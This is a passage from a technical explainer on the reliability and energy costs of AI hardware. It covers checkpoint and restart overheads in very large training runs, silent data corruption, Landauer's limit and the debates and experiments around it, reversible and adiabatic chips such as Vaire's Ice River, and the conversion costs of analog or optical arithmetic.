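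Suppose each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, close to the Llama 3 rate. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between failures falls in proportion to the number of GPUs, so a job with 100,000 chips fails every half hour. Let M be the time between failures, δ the time needed to save a checkpoint and τ the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes a share δ/τ of the time. Each failure wastes half an interval on average, which is a share τ/2M. The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, at

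τ = √(2 × δ × M)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 30), or about 8 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take up about 13% of the time, so the job loses roughly a quarter of its time. While the loss is small, it grows with the square root of the number of chips. With a million chips and one-minute checkpoints, the job would lose more than 60% of its time.

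Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs after a failure took up to 10 minutes, partly because every GPU had to set up its network connections again. With a failure every 18 minutes, 10-minute restarts leave only 44% of the time for training.

Their solution divides the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 carry on, and the failed group later copies the current state from a healthy one. Google uses a similar method. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that each interruption delays the job by tens of seconds, after which it runs at about 97% of full speed until the failed part returns.

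The table applies these methods to the example of a failure every 30 minutes, assuming that repairs take 10 minutes and, for Google's method, that each interruption wastes 30 seconds. The rows for partial restarts leave out the occasional full checkpoint.

| Method | Time lost |
|---|---|
| One-minute checkpoints, instant restart | 24% |
| Five-second checkpoints, instant restart | 7% |
| One-minute checkpoints, 10-minute restart | 53% |
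| Five-second checkpoints, 10-minute restart | 39% |
| Partial restart, three-minute stall (Meta) | 12% |
| Partial restart, 30-second stall (Google) | 3% |

Once checkpoints are fast, restarts cause most of the lost training time. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that partial restarts would raise useful training time from 44% to 80% at their own failure rate. That may be slightly optimistic, because in their test on 98,000 GPUs, the job stalled for three minutes when a group failed and for about 100 seconds more when it rejoined. Those delays would lower the figure to about 72%, though they have since fixed two problems that caused 90 seconds of the delay. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, repeatedly removing and restoring groups did not noticeably harm the finished model.

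At Google, faster recovery increased the share of training time that was useful, while larger scale reduced it. Keeping copies of the model in memory helped raise the share from 85% to 97% for Gemini 1.0. It was 93% for Gemini 2.5, which used more chips across several data centers, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

### What silent errors do to a model

The effect of an error depends partly on which bit is wrong. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. Flipping the last fraction bit changes a number by less than 1%. Flipping the top exponent bit of a number smaller than 1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. Many simulations flip one bit at a time, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates and found that most corrupted values had several wrong bits.

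In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on a healthy server and on each of 15 defective servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The software was deterministic, so any difference came from the hardware. The errors changed the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by at most about 5% in any step. The training loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, stayed close to normal, but the weights gradually drifted away from those of the healthy run. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models on the defective servers, most turned out normal, but a sudden jump in the loss ruined some of them.

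A normal loss is weak evidence that a training run is free of errors. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, inserted errors into different parts of two small language models. Errors in most parts of the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, caused a large jump in the loss that then faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage.

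Larger models may be more fragile. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports that the harm from silent data corruption depends strongly on how stable the training already is. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) were able to limit the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights by detecting suspicious updates and repeating the last training step (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*).

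### Could AI chips run with less margin?

Neural networks tolerate a lot of imprecision, as their use of 4-bit numbers shows. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. If networks can tolerate errors like these, AI chips might be able to run at a lower voltage, even if that causes some mistakes.

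Low voltage tends to cause large errors. It slows the circuits, so signals with the longest paths arrive too late. In an adder, these are often the carries into the highest bits, which change the result most. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) found that flipping one high bit in a medical language model changed its text for 85% of the questions it answered correctly without the flip, though some of the changed answers may still have been correct.

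Chips also do work that tolerates no errors, such as calculating memory addresses. In one of ByteDance's cases, a wrong index made a program read outside its allotted memory and crash. A designer could lower the voltage of the multipliers alone, but this would save less energy and require a separate power supply for them.

Catching errors is more promising than ignoring them. To check a matrix product C = A × B, the chip can add up the columns of B, multiply A by that sum, and compare the product with the sum of the columns of C. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. Rounding makes the two results differ slightly even on fault-free hardware, so small errors can go unnoticed. Lei and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the sums at 32-bit precision. Their system combines such checks with others, and it slowed production training by 0.86% when checking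 a sample of the operations. Google's Ironwood chip repeats a random sample of its vector operations in otherwise idle slots, with no loss of speed.

Lowering the voltage by 5% would save about 10% of the switching energy, which is more than the overhead of these checks. But operators designed the checks to find a few defective chips, and a fleet running at the edge of its voltage range could produce errors far more often. Each correction takes time, and the checks would also miss more errors. The experiments described here inserted errors or used defective hardware, and none lowered the voltage of healthy accelerators during a large training run, so the possible saving is uncertain. It cannot exceed the extra energy the margin requires, about a third in the earlier example.

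## What is the least energy a computation can use?

Even a chip with no defects and no safety margin would need energy to keep its signals above thermal noise, and it would release heat whenever it discarded information. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the least heat that discarding information can release.

### Landauer's limit

A simple model of a bit is a small particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well represents 0 and the right well represents 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left well, wherever it started. The same procedure has to work from either starting position, so two possible states become one, and the bit's original value can't be determined from the result.

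Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q released at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2

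At 300 K, kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A colder chip has a lower limit, but even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy cooling it to bring the total back to the room-temperature limit.

Logic gates discard information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Two random inputs hold 2 bits of information and the output holds 0.81, so a gate that keeps only its output loses 1.19 bits. Erasing predictable data can take less energy. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, point out that setting a bit to 0 need not use any energy if it is certain to be 0 already. For a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten, the minimum is 47% of the minimum for a random bit.

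### Maxwell's demon

Landauer's limit became famous partly because it seemed to solve an old puzzle. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference without doing any work. Leo Szilard reduced the idea to a box with one molecule. The demon slides in a partition, notes which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the partition toward the empty side. Each cycle turns up to kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work, and repeating the cycle endlessly would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

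Szilard and others thought that the demon's measurement must use up the energy the demon gained. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) recounts how Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found that a measurement can in principle use no energy, but that it leaves one bit in the demon's memory. To start the next cycle in the same condition, the demon has to erase that bit, which takes at least the kT ln 2 of energy it gained.

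A demon with plenty of blank memory could put off erasure and the heat it releases. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a machine supplied with blank memory from outside can record information while releasing almost no heat. Blank memory is therefore a resource, like fuel, and an energy budget is misleading if it leaves out the energy needed to prepare it. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, rejects Bennett's answer and argues for the older one, that the demon fails because measurement produces entropy.

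### Has anyone proved the limit?

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, rejects the step in the derivation above that gives an unknown bit more entropy than a known one. In a working memory, a high barrier holds the particle in one well whether or not anyone knows which. Norton argues that only a particle that wanders between the wells has the extra k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy. He lays out the standard argument in the magazine Inference, and says it wrongly equates ignorance about the data with this wandering. He repeats this criticism in *Too Good to Be True* (Norton, 2026). He attributes the energy lost in erasure to the usual method, which lowers the barrier, lets the particle spread irreversibly into both wells, and then pushes it into one. A better method might avoid that loss.

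Defenders reply that the same erasure procedure has to work for both values of a bit. A device that checked the bit and then chose a procedure that used less energy would hold a record of the bit, which it would also have to erase. Jordan and Manikandan, in *Some Like It Hot*, add that if erasure took no energy, Szilard's engine could violate the second law.

Norton and John Earman argued in the 1990s that this last reply is circular. If a proof of Landauer's limit assumes the second law, nobody can use the limit to defend that law against a demon. Bennett conceded in 2003 that the limit alone does not rule out a demon. This matters less for computers, because an engineer can take the second law for granted. Norton's point about entropy is more serious and remains in dispute. *Going Round in Circles* describes how James Ladyman and others offered a new proof, Norton called it unsound, and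 Ladyman and a colleague defended it.

Norton also argues that kT ln 2 understates the energy a real computation needs. According to *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, random molecular motion prevents a nearly reversible process from finishing reliably, and driving it to completion creates entropy at every step, including steps that erase nothing.

### Experimental tests

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account of the first direct test, which the same group published in 2012. Their bit was a silica bead 2 micrometers across, suspended in water. A laser beam created two wells by jumping between two points about 1 micrometer apart, 10,000 times a second. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water to drag the bead toward the chosen well, and raised the barrier again.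 They used the drag force and the bead's recorded path to calculate the heat.

Slower erasure released less heat. The average heat, extrapolated to an infinitely slow process, was 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. The bead ended in the intended well at most about 95% of the time, and the average covers only these successful runs.

Jun and colleagues removed this weakness. They tracked a particle 200 nanometers wide with a camera and updated the electric fields pushing it every 10 milliseconds, so that it moved as if it sat in one of two wells separated by a barrier 13 kT high. Complete erasure required 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the slow limit. A similar cycle that left the particle equally likely to end in either well, and so erased nothing, required 0.05 kT. The difference is strong evidence that the heat comes from merging two states and not from moving the particle.

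Hong, Lambson and colleagues tested something closer to a real memory in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016). Their bits were flat magnets less than 100 nanometers across, each magnetized in one of two directions. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the directions, and a second, at right angles, set the new value. A laser measured about 10,000 magnets at once. Five trials at room temperature averaged (6.1 ± 1.4) × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, about twice Landauer's limit. A set of runs at 300 to 400 K gave 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Hong and colleagues attribute most of the excess to small misalignments between the magnets. Neither figure includes the energy used to produce the magnetic fields, and a full sweep of the fields took 20 minutes.

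Later work covers other hardware, including a tiny mechanical device (Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*) and a single trapped ion, described in *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an erasure between two unequal wells that took less than kT ln 2. It seems to break the limit because moving a particle into a wider well increases its entropy, which offsets part of the entropy that erasure removes.

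These experiments confirm the predicted energy use for the procedures tested. They cannot fully resolve Norton's objection, because the bead and particle tests first lowered the barrier, the step he considers wasteful.

### Why noise demands more

A bit also has to stay stored until the computer reads it. Thermal motion sometimes carries a particle over a barrier of height E, with a probability that falls roughly as e^(−E/kT). In Bérut and colleagues' experiment, the bead changed wells about every 10 seconds with a barrier of 2.2 kT, and about every 3,000 seconds with a barrier of just over 8 kT. The ratio of 300 is close to the e^5.8, or 330, that the formula predicts.

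A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. An error rate of 10⁻²⁵ needs

E = kT × ln(10²⁵) ≈ 58 kT

or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 83 times Landauer's limit. Such a tiny error rate is not excessive. A chip with ten billion gates, each switching 100 million times a second, has 10¹⁸ chances of an error every second. At a rate of 10⁻²⁵ it would make one error about every four months, but 100,000 such chips would together make one every 100 seconds. Reducing that to one in about 30 years would take 74 kT. Reliability is thus cheap once the signal is well above the noise, since each further factor of ten costs only 2.3 kT.

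A circuit does not have to turn all of this signal energy into heat, but ordinary CMOS does so every time it switches.

### The cost of speed

Landauer's limit applies to infinitely slow erasure. Moving a particle faster increases the friction on it, so halving the time doubles the energy lost over the same distance. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the minimum work W for an eraser with complete control over the shape of the wells:

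ln 2 + σ²/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2σ²/(Dτ)

Here τ is the time allowed, σ² the variance of the particle's position before erasure, and D a measure of how quickly it moves at random. The ratio σ²/D is roughly the time the particle would take to wander between the wells unaided. Erasing the bit in a tenth of that time requires at least 5.7 kT. In the earlier bead and particle experiments, the excess over kT ln 2 was three to six times the minimum for their speed.

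The bead is slow because it is large and water is viscous. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) applies the same kind of bound to electronic memory. *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) suggests that erasing a bit stored as a single electron takes at least about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 300 K that is 25 femtoseconds, around a hundredth of the time today's logic gates take to switch.

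### The cost of connecting gates

Joining gates into a circuit wastes additional energy. A designer can tune a gate to waste as little energy as possible for one pattern of inputs, but the gate then wastes more on any other pattern. Yadav, Yousef and Wolpert (2025), in *Minimal Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Circuits*, call this extra loss the mismatch cost. When a circuit runs repeatedly, new inputs arrive while the gates still hold results from the previous run. Each gate update creates some correlations and destroys others, so no tuning suits every run. Yadav and colleagues derive a minimum loss that is above zero whatever the gates are made of, and show that under certain conditions it grows at most in proportion to the number of gates.

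A circuit can waste energy without losing information. In an example from Condon and colleagues, two distant gates each receive a copy of the same random bit, and one erases its copy. The circuit still has the bit, but the erasing gate cannot use the distant copy, so it must release kT ln 2 of energy that cannot be recovered. In some other cases, a very slow process can in principle recover the heat from erasure by later letting the bit become random again.

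The layout of a circuit therefore affects its minimum energy. Condon and colleagues compare two ways to check whether n random bits are all 1. A tree of AND gates needs a number of steps proportional to log n, and its unavoidable energy loss is proportional to n. A chain that takes in one bit at a time needs about n steps, but its loss stays below a fixed amount for any n, because its running result soon becomes almost certain to be 0 and erasing a nearly certain bit dissipates very little energy. These figures assume ideal gates that work infinitely slowly.

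### How far above the minimum are present chips?

These theoretical energies are all much smaller than the energy of a real switching event. *Minimax entropy production for arbitrary processes* (2026) puts the worst-case mismatch cost of an AND gate at kT ln 3, because three input pairs share one output. The last row of the table is calculated for a gate that drives one micrometer of wire, with a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads, at 0.7 volts, and excludes the transistors' own capacitance.

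| Energy | In units of kT | Joules at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, infinitely slowly | 0.69 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Worst-case mismatch, one AND gate | 1.1 | 4.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Signal with an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ | 58 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Lowest switching energies in 2014 (Jun and colleagues) | about 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switching one micrometer of wire at 0.7 volts | 12,000 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The wire uses about 17,000 times Landauer's limit and 200 times the energy of the reliable signal. Markov's figures for whole chips in 2014 suggest a similar gap. A 100-watt chip with a billion gates, running at 1 GHz, uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules per gate per clock cycle.

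Thermal noise on the wire does not explain this gap. A signal of 58 kT on the same wire would need only about 0.05 volts, but a transistor needs a swing of at least 0.06 volts to change its current even tenfold. A different kind of switch could in principle use much less energy before noise became the limit. With a gap this large, the argument over Landauer's proof makes no practical difference.

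### Quantum and gravitational bounds

Other physical laws limit speed and storage, but current hardware is even further from those limits. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where E is the energy it contains, not the energy it uses up, and h is Planck's constant. This is about 6 × 10³³ states per second for each joule. Bremermann's limit, which is based on all the energy in a computer's mass, is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Even if each operation counted as 10,000 bits and the hardware weighed only a kilogram, the B200 would fall short of this limit by a factor of about 5 × 10³⁰. The Bekenstein bound, which comes from the physics of black holes, limits the information inside a sphere of given size and energy. For one kilogram within a radius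 of 10 centimeters, the bound is 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, while an accelerator with 192 GB of memory stores about 1.5 × 10¹² bits.

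## Can reversible computing avoid Landauer's limit?

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle use less than kT ln 2 of energy per operation. In present chips, reversible computing could save far more than kT ln 2 per operation, because circuits that preserve information can also recover most of the signal energy that ordinary CMOS turns into heat.

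### Gates that run backward

A computation is logically reversible if each possible output comes from only one input, as IEEE's *Reversible Computing* explains. AND and OR gates fail this test, but the Toffoli gate passes it. This gate has three inputs, leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c XOR (a AND b))

In a Toffoli gate with inputs a, b and c, the third output is a AND b if c starts at 0, and a NAND b if c starts at 1. Designers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. A second Toffoli gate undoes any change to the third bit, which restores the original inputs. The drawback is that every gate also outputs a and b, which an ordinary circuit would discard.

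### Compute, copy, uncompute

These leftover bits accumulate. Landauer considered a machine that kept a record of every step, but concluded that the record would soon fill its memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* In 1973, Charles Bennett found a way to clear the record without erasing it. The machine runs the computation forward, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the computation backward. The backward run returns the intermediate bits to their starting values, leaving only the input and the answer.

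Running the computation backward roughly doubles the work, and the machine has to store every intermediate state until then. Bennett showed in 1989 that it can store fewer states if it uncomputes some early and recomputes them later. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) gives the limits of this method. With room for S saved states, a machine can complete at most 2^(S−1) steps without erasing anything. Each additional saved state doubles this maximum but nearly triples the number of operations needed to reach it. A computation of 1,024 steps takes 2,047 operations if the machine can store all 1,024 states, but about 59,000 with Bennett's method if it has room for only 11.

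Some erasure can therefore save energy. Suppose a reversible operation takes one unit of energy, erasing a saved state takes eight, and the machine has room for four states. The best schedule advances four steps with nine reversible operations and then erases one state, for a total of 17 units, or 4.25 per step. Erasing a state at every step would take nine units per step. If erasure takes less energy than a reversible operation, the machine should always erase.

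### Charging a wire slowly

An ordinary gate wastes CV²/2 when it charges a wire of capacitance C, because the full supply voltage V at first lies across the transistor's resistance R. The loss is the same whatever the resistance. Adiabatic charging starts the supply at the wire's own voltage and raises it gradually. If the ramp takes a time T much longer than RC, the current I stays at about CV/T, and the heat is

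I²RT = (RC/T) × CV²

Lowering the supply again draws the charge back out, with the same small loss.

Charging a 1-femtofarad wire to 0.7 volts through 10,000 ohms, which gives an RC time constant of 10 picoseconds, wastes 0.245 femtojoules if the voltage is applied abruptly. Ramping the voltage up over 100 picoseconds wastes 0.049 femtojoules, five times less, and ramping it up over 1 nanosecond wastes 0.0049 femtojoules, 50 times less.

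A transistor in the circuit also must not switch on while there is a voltage across it, or switch off while it carries current (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026, *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*). Breaking either rule wastes an amount of energy that a slower ramp does not reduce.

These rules are the practical reason for reversible logic. Charge can return to the supply only through a path that matches the wire's value, and the circuit can open that path only while it holds the information that produced the value. Otherwise, it has to dump the charge. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore wastes a full CV², which even for a micrometer of wire is tens of thousands of times kT ln 2.

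### Slower chips in larger numbers

The energy an adiabatic chip wastes per operation is proportional to its clock speed. At half the speed, it does half as many operations per second and wastes half as much energy on each, so its power falls to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed with half the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British startup Vaire, makes this argument in an interview with von Hippel (2025), *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*. Ordinary chips also become more efficient at lower speeds, but only until their voltage reaches the lowest level at which they work reliably.

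The extra chips cost money. The table uses the earlier example of a 700-watt AI die, with wafers at $20,000, half the dies defective, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It assumes that an adiabatic die costs the same, also draws 700 watts at full speed, and wastes energy only through resistance.

| Dies | Clock speed | Total power | Cost of dies | Electricity, five years | Total cost |
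|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 700 W | $615 | $2,450 | $3,065 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 350 W | $1,230 | $1,225 | $2,455 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 175 W | $2,460 | $610 | $3,070 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 70 W | $6,150 | $245 | $6,395 |

Two dies are the cheapest choice. Ten dies cut power by 90% but double the total cost, and packaging and memory would add to the cost of each extra die. Slow chips make more sense where electricity is scarce, or where engineers want to stack dies that would otherwise overheat.

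### Vaire's Ice River chip

Students at MIT built reversible chips in the 1990s. The circuits recovered energy, but the external power supply then lost it, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025). Vaire's test chip, Ice River, has an on-chip power supply: a resonator, which is a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The resonator produces a voltage that ramps up, holds steady and ramps down. In Science News's *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Michael Frank, who worked on the MIT chips and is now at Vaire, says Ice River is the first chip to combine such a supply with reversible logic.

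The chip uses 22 nm CMOS and runs at 500 MHz. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, its energy recovery factor was 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as

Rf = energy used by the logic per cycle / energy lost as heat per cycle

An ordinary circuit loses all the energy it uses, so its factor, Rf, is 1. The share of energy saved is 1 − 1/Rf, which gives 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder.

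Press reports gave energy savings of 30% and 50%. The 30% figure describes the physical chip, which Vaire tested in August 2025, and matches the saving for the adder. The 50% figure, equivalent to a factor of 2, is older. Kahn's *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* (2025) reported that it came from a computer simulation of the resonator alone. Vaire said that it left out significant additional energy overheads, according to BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip capable of recycling 50% of its* (2025).

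The 29% saving also depends on the baseline. Science News describes the baseline as a regular chip doing the same computation, while Quantum Zeitgeist describes it as a standard abrupt driver on the test structures. If the second account is right, the 29% does not account for the energy used by the reversible adder's extra circuitry. In that case, an ordinary adder that switched 29% less capacitance would use no more energy than Ice River's.

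Ice River is far from a useful processor. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the team kept the logic simple and unoptimized, with only shift registers and adders. A second chip would aim for competitive speed, power and area. In late November 2026, Vaire's website listed no second chip and no measurements by an outside laboratory, although the company had sent out test kits in the spring of 2025. Vaire has said it plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028.

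### The resonator

Engineers rate a resonator by its quality factor Q, which is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle. Keeping half the energy in each cycle requires a Q of about 13, keeping 99% requires about 630, and keeping 99.97% requires about 21,000. Coils made from the wiring of an ordinary chip typically reach only 10 to 20. Vaire plans to use a microscopic vibrating part instead and expects it to recover 99.97% of the energy, according to Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology promises to solve the computing industry's energy* (2025).

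*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) attributes the failure of earlier projects mainly to losses in the resonator's inductor. A reversible chip takes in about as much power as the ordinary chip it replaces and then returns most of it, so the inductors have to handle the full flow. The paper proposes superconducting inductors that store energy in the motion of charge carriers rather than in a magnetic field, which lets them sit closer together. One layer would be enough for a chip that controls a quantum computer and uses at most 165 milliwatts. Converting an AI accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers, all needing refrigeration.

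### Leakage and extra circuits

Running more slowly stops saving energy when leakage takes over. Thornton gives the energy a real circuit wastes per cycle as approximately

E = (RC/T) × CV² + fixed losses + leakage power × T

If the example wire's transistor leaks 1 nanoampere, the sum of the first and last terms is smallest when the ramp lasts about 2.6 nanoseconds. The total is then 1/66 of that for abrupt charging, before fixed losses. Reducing the leakage 100-fold would lower this minimum only tenfold, and the circuit would have to run ten times more slowly to reach it. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) lists ways to reduce leakage, including higher threshold voltages, thicker insulation under the gate, and cooling.

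However, higher thresholds can increase the fixed losses. Łukowski and colleagues simulated a common type of adiabatic circuit in TSMC's 16 nm process. The circuit returns charge through a transistor that shuts off once the supply falls below its threshold voltage, which traps the remaining charge. With a threshold of 0.3 volts and a supply of 0.7 volts, the trapped charge holds 18% of the energy on the wire. In their simulations, low-threshold transistors used less energy above about 100 MHz, while standard ones used less at lower speeds because they leaked less. At best, the adiabatic circuits used about a fifth of the energy of ordinary CMOS, at reduced speeds and higher supply voltages.

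These circuits also need more transistors. Each signal usually travels on a pair of wires, with one wire carrying the opposite of the other. Gates work in a fixed sequence, so a signal needed at a later stage has to pass through extra gates that delay it. In Łukowski and colleagues' circuit for comparing two 4-bit numbers, 11 of the 22 gates only delay signals.

One wire of each pair also charges and discharges in every clock cycle, even if the signal stays the same. An ordinary wire that charges and discharges once in ten cycles uses CV² over those ten cycles, so an adiabatic wire has to recover 90% of its energy to match it. AI arithmetic suits adiabatic circuits better than most work does because it keeps its circuits busy.

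Designers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton's RENESIS software converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible adiabatic one and chooses among designs by their energy use. Optional extra steps in the software improved 15 of 19 circuits not used to develop it, with a median energy 9% below its default result. These figures exclude the energy used to generate and distribute the ramped power supply. Thornton expects the technique to suit repetitive calculations, including arithmetic in accelerators, rather than general-purpose processors.

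### Memory

A reversible processor can uncompute intermediate results, but it eventually has to erase old inputs and outputs to make room for new ones. This uses little energy when a long calculation leaves only a few bits to erase. The larger problem is that reversible arithmetic does not reduce the energy needed to read ordinary memory. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model serving 180 users, each token took about 0.04 joules for memory reads and 0.02 for arithmetic, so even arithmetic that used no energy would save only a third of the total. With a single user, it would save less than 1%.

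### Could the savings reach 4,000-fold?

Earley says reversible chips could in principle bring a 4,000-fold improvement over 10 to 15 years. That would require recovering 99.975% of the energy, after counting all losses in the power supply. The table compares results so far. Its older entries come from *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023). Its highest entry comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, which describes work by Frank's former group.

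| Circuit | Process | Evidence | Reduction in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice River adder | 22 nm | Measured | 1.41× |
| Ice River capacitor array | 22 nm | Measured | 1.77× |
| Earlier adiabatic logic | 130 nm | Measured | about 5× |
| Łukowski and colleagues | 16 nm | Simulated | up to about 5× |
| Earlier reversible circuits | 350 nm | Simulated | about 10× |
| Sandia, per device | 350 nm | Simulated | up to about 5,000× |
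| Sandia, including extra circuitry | 350 nm | Simulated | more than 100× |

Sandia's circuits do better in simulation partly because they follow both switching rules. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) argues that almost all other "adiabatic" designs break these rules somewhere. But the simulations assume a nearly perfect power supply. Frank wrote on Hacker News, as mikepfrank, that savings of 10,000-fold or more depend on ideal waveforms, and that the whole challenge is to recover the energy efficiently. The group designed a resonator to recover more than 99.9% of the energy. If it recovered exactly 99.9%, the total saving could not exceed 1,000-fold, however efficient the logic was.

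Thermal noise could become a problem too. Switching a micrometer of wire at 0.7 volts now takes about 12,000 kT, so a 4,000-fold reduction would leave about 3 kT. At that level, Norton's argument that noise makes every step waste energy, even without erasure, would start to matter.

Skeptics also point to the field's history. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programs that built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to one complex enough to sell. The paper describes an "infinite loop" in which each new project wins funding to reach the same milestone as the last. DeBenedictis nevertheless told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, called the result exciting but expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream,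 because adiabatic circuits are slow and using more chips to compensate raises the cost.

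## Can light or analog circuits do the arithmetic more cheaply?

Reversible chips would still calculate with bits, but an analog computer represents a number by a physical quantity, such as a voltage or the brightness of a light beam. It gets its answer from how that quantity behaves. For AI, the most useful calculation is the matrix-vector product, in which every output is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. A grid of resistors or a sheet of partly transparent pixels can do thousands of these multiplications at once using very little energy. But the rest of the computer is digital, so converters have to turn the inputs into analog signals and the outputs back into bits.

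### The cost of conversion

Multiplying a vector of N numbers by an N × N matrix takes N² multiplications but only N conversions from digital to analog and N back. If converting one input and one output takes energy E in total, conversion adds E/N to the energy of each multiplication. *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023) assumes about 1 picojoule per bit for fetching and converting data, with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, which makes E about 12 picojoules. It gives the energy of one multiplication and addition on Nvidia's A100 as 0.3 picojoules.

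| N | Conversion energy per multiplication (picojoules) | Largest possible advantage over the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.19 | 1.6× |
| 256 | 0.047 | 6× |
| 1,024 | 0.012 | 26× |
| 4,096 | 0.0029 | 100× |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 250× |

These are upper limits, because some of the energy use grows with the number of weights and so does not shrink per multiplication as N rises. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) draws this distinction for optical machines. Anderson and colleagues assume that holding each weight in place takes 5.6 microwatts. If the machine computes a new product every 0.1 nanoseconds, that adds only 0.00056 picojoules per multiplication. If it computes one every 54 nanoseconds, holding the weights alone takes as much energy as the A100's arithmetic, so an analog machine has to be fast as well as large to save energy.

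Higher precision also takes more energy. A converter typically samples the signal on a capacitor, where thermal motion adds a random voltage of about √(kT/C). Each extra bit of precision requires halving that noise, which takes four times the capacitance and so four times the energy. The minimum energy for b bits is roughly kT × 4ᵇ, or 0.0003 picojoules at 8 bits, 0.07 at 12 and 18 at 16. Real converters use far more than the minimum at low precision because their other circuits need power, so the fourfold rule applies mainly to high-precision converters. Going from 8 bits to 16 raises the converter's thermal minimum 65,536-fold, but a digital multiplier's energy only about fourfold.

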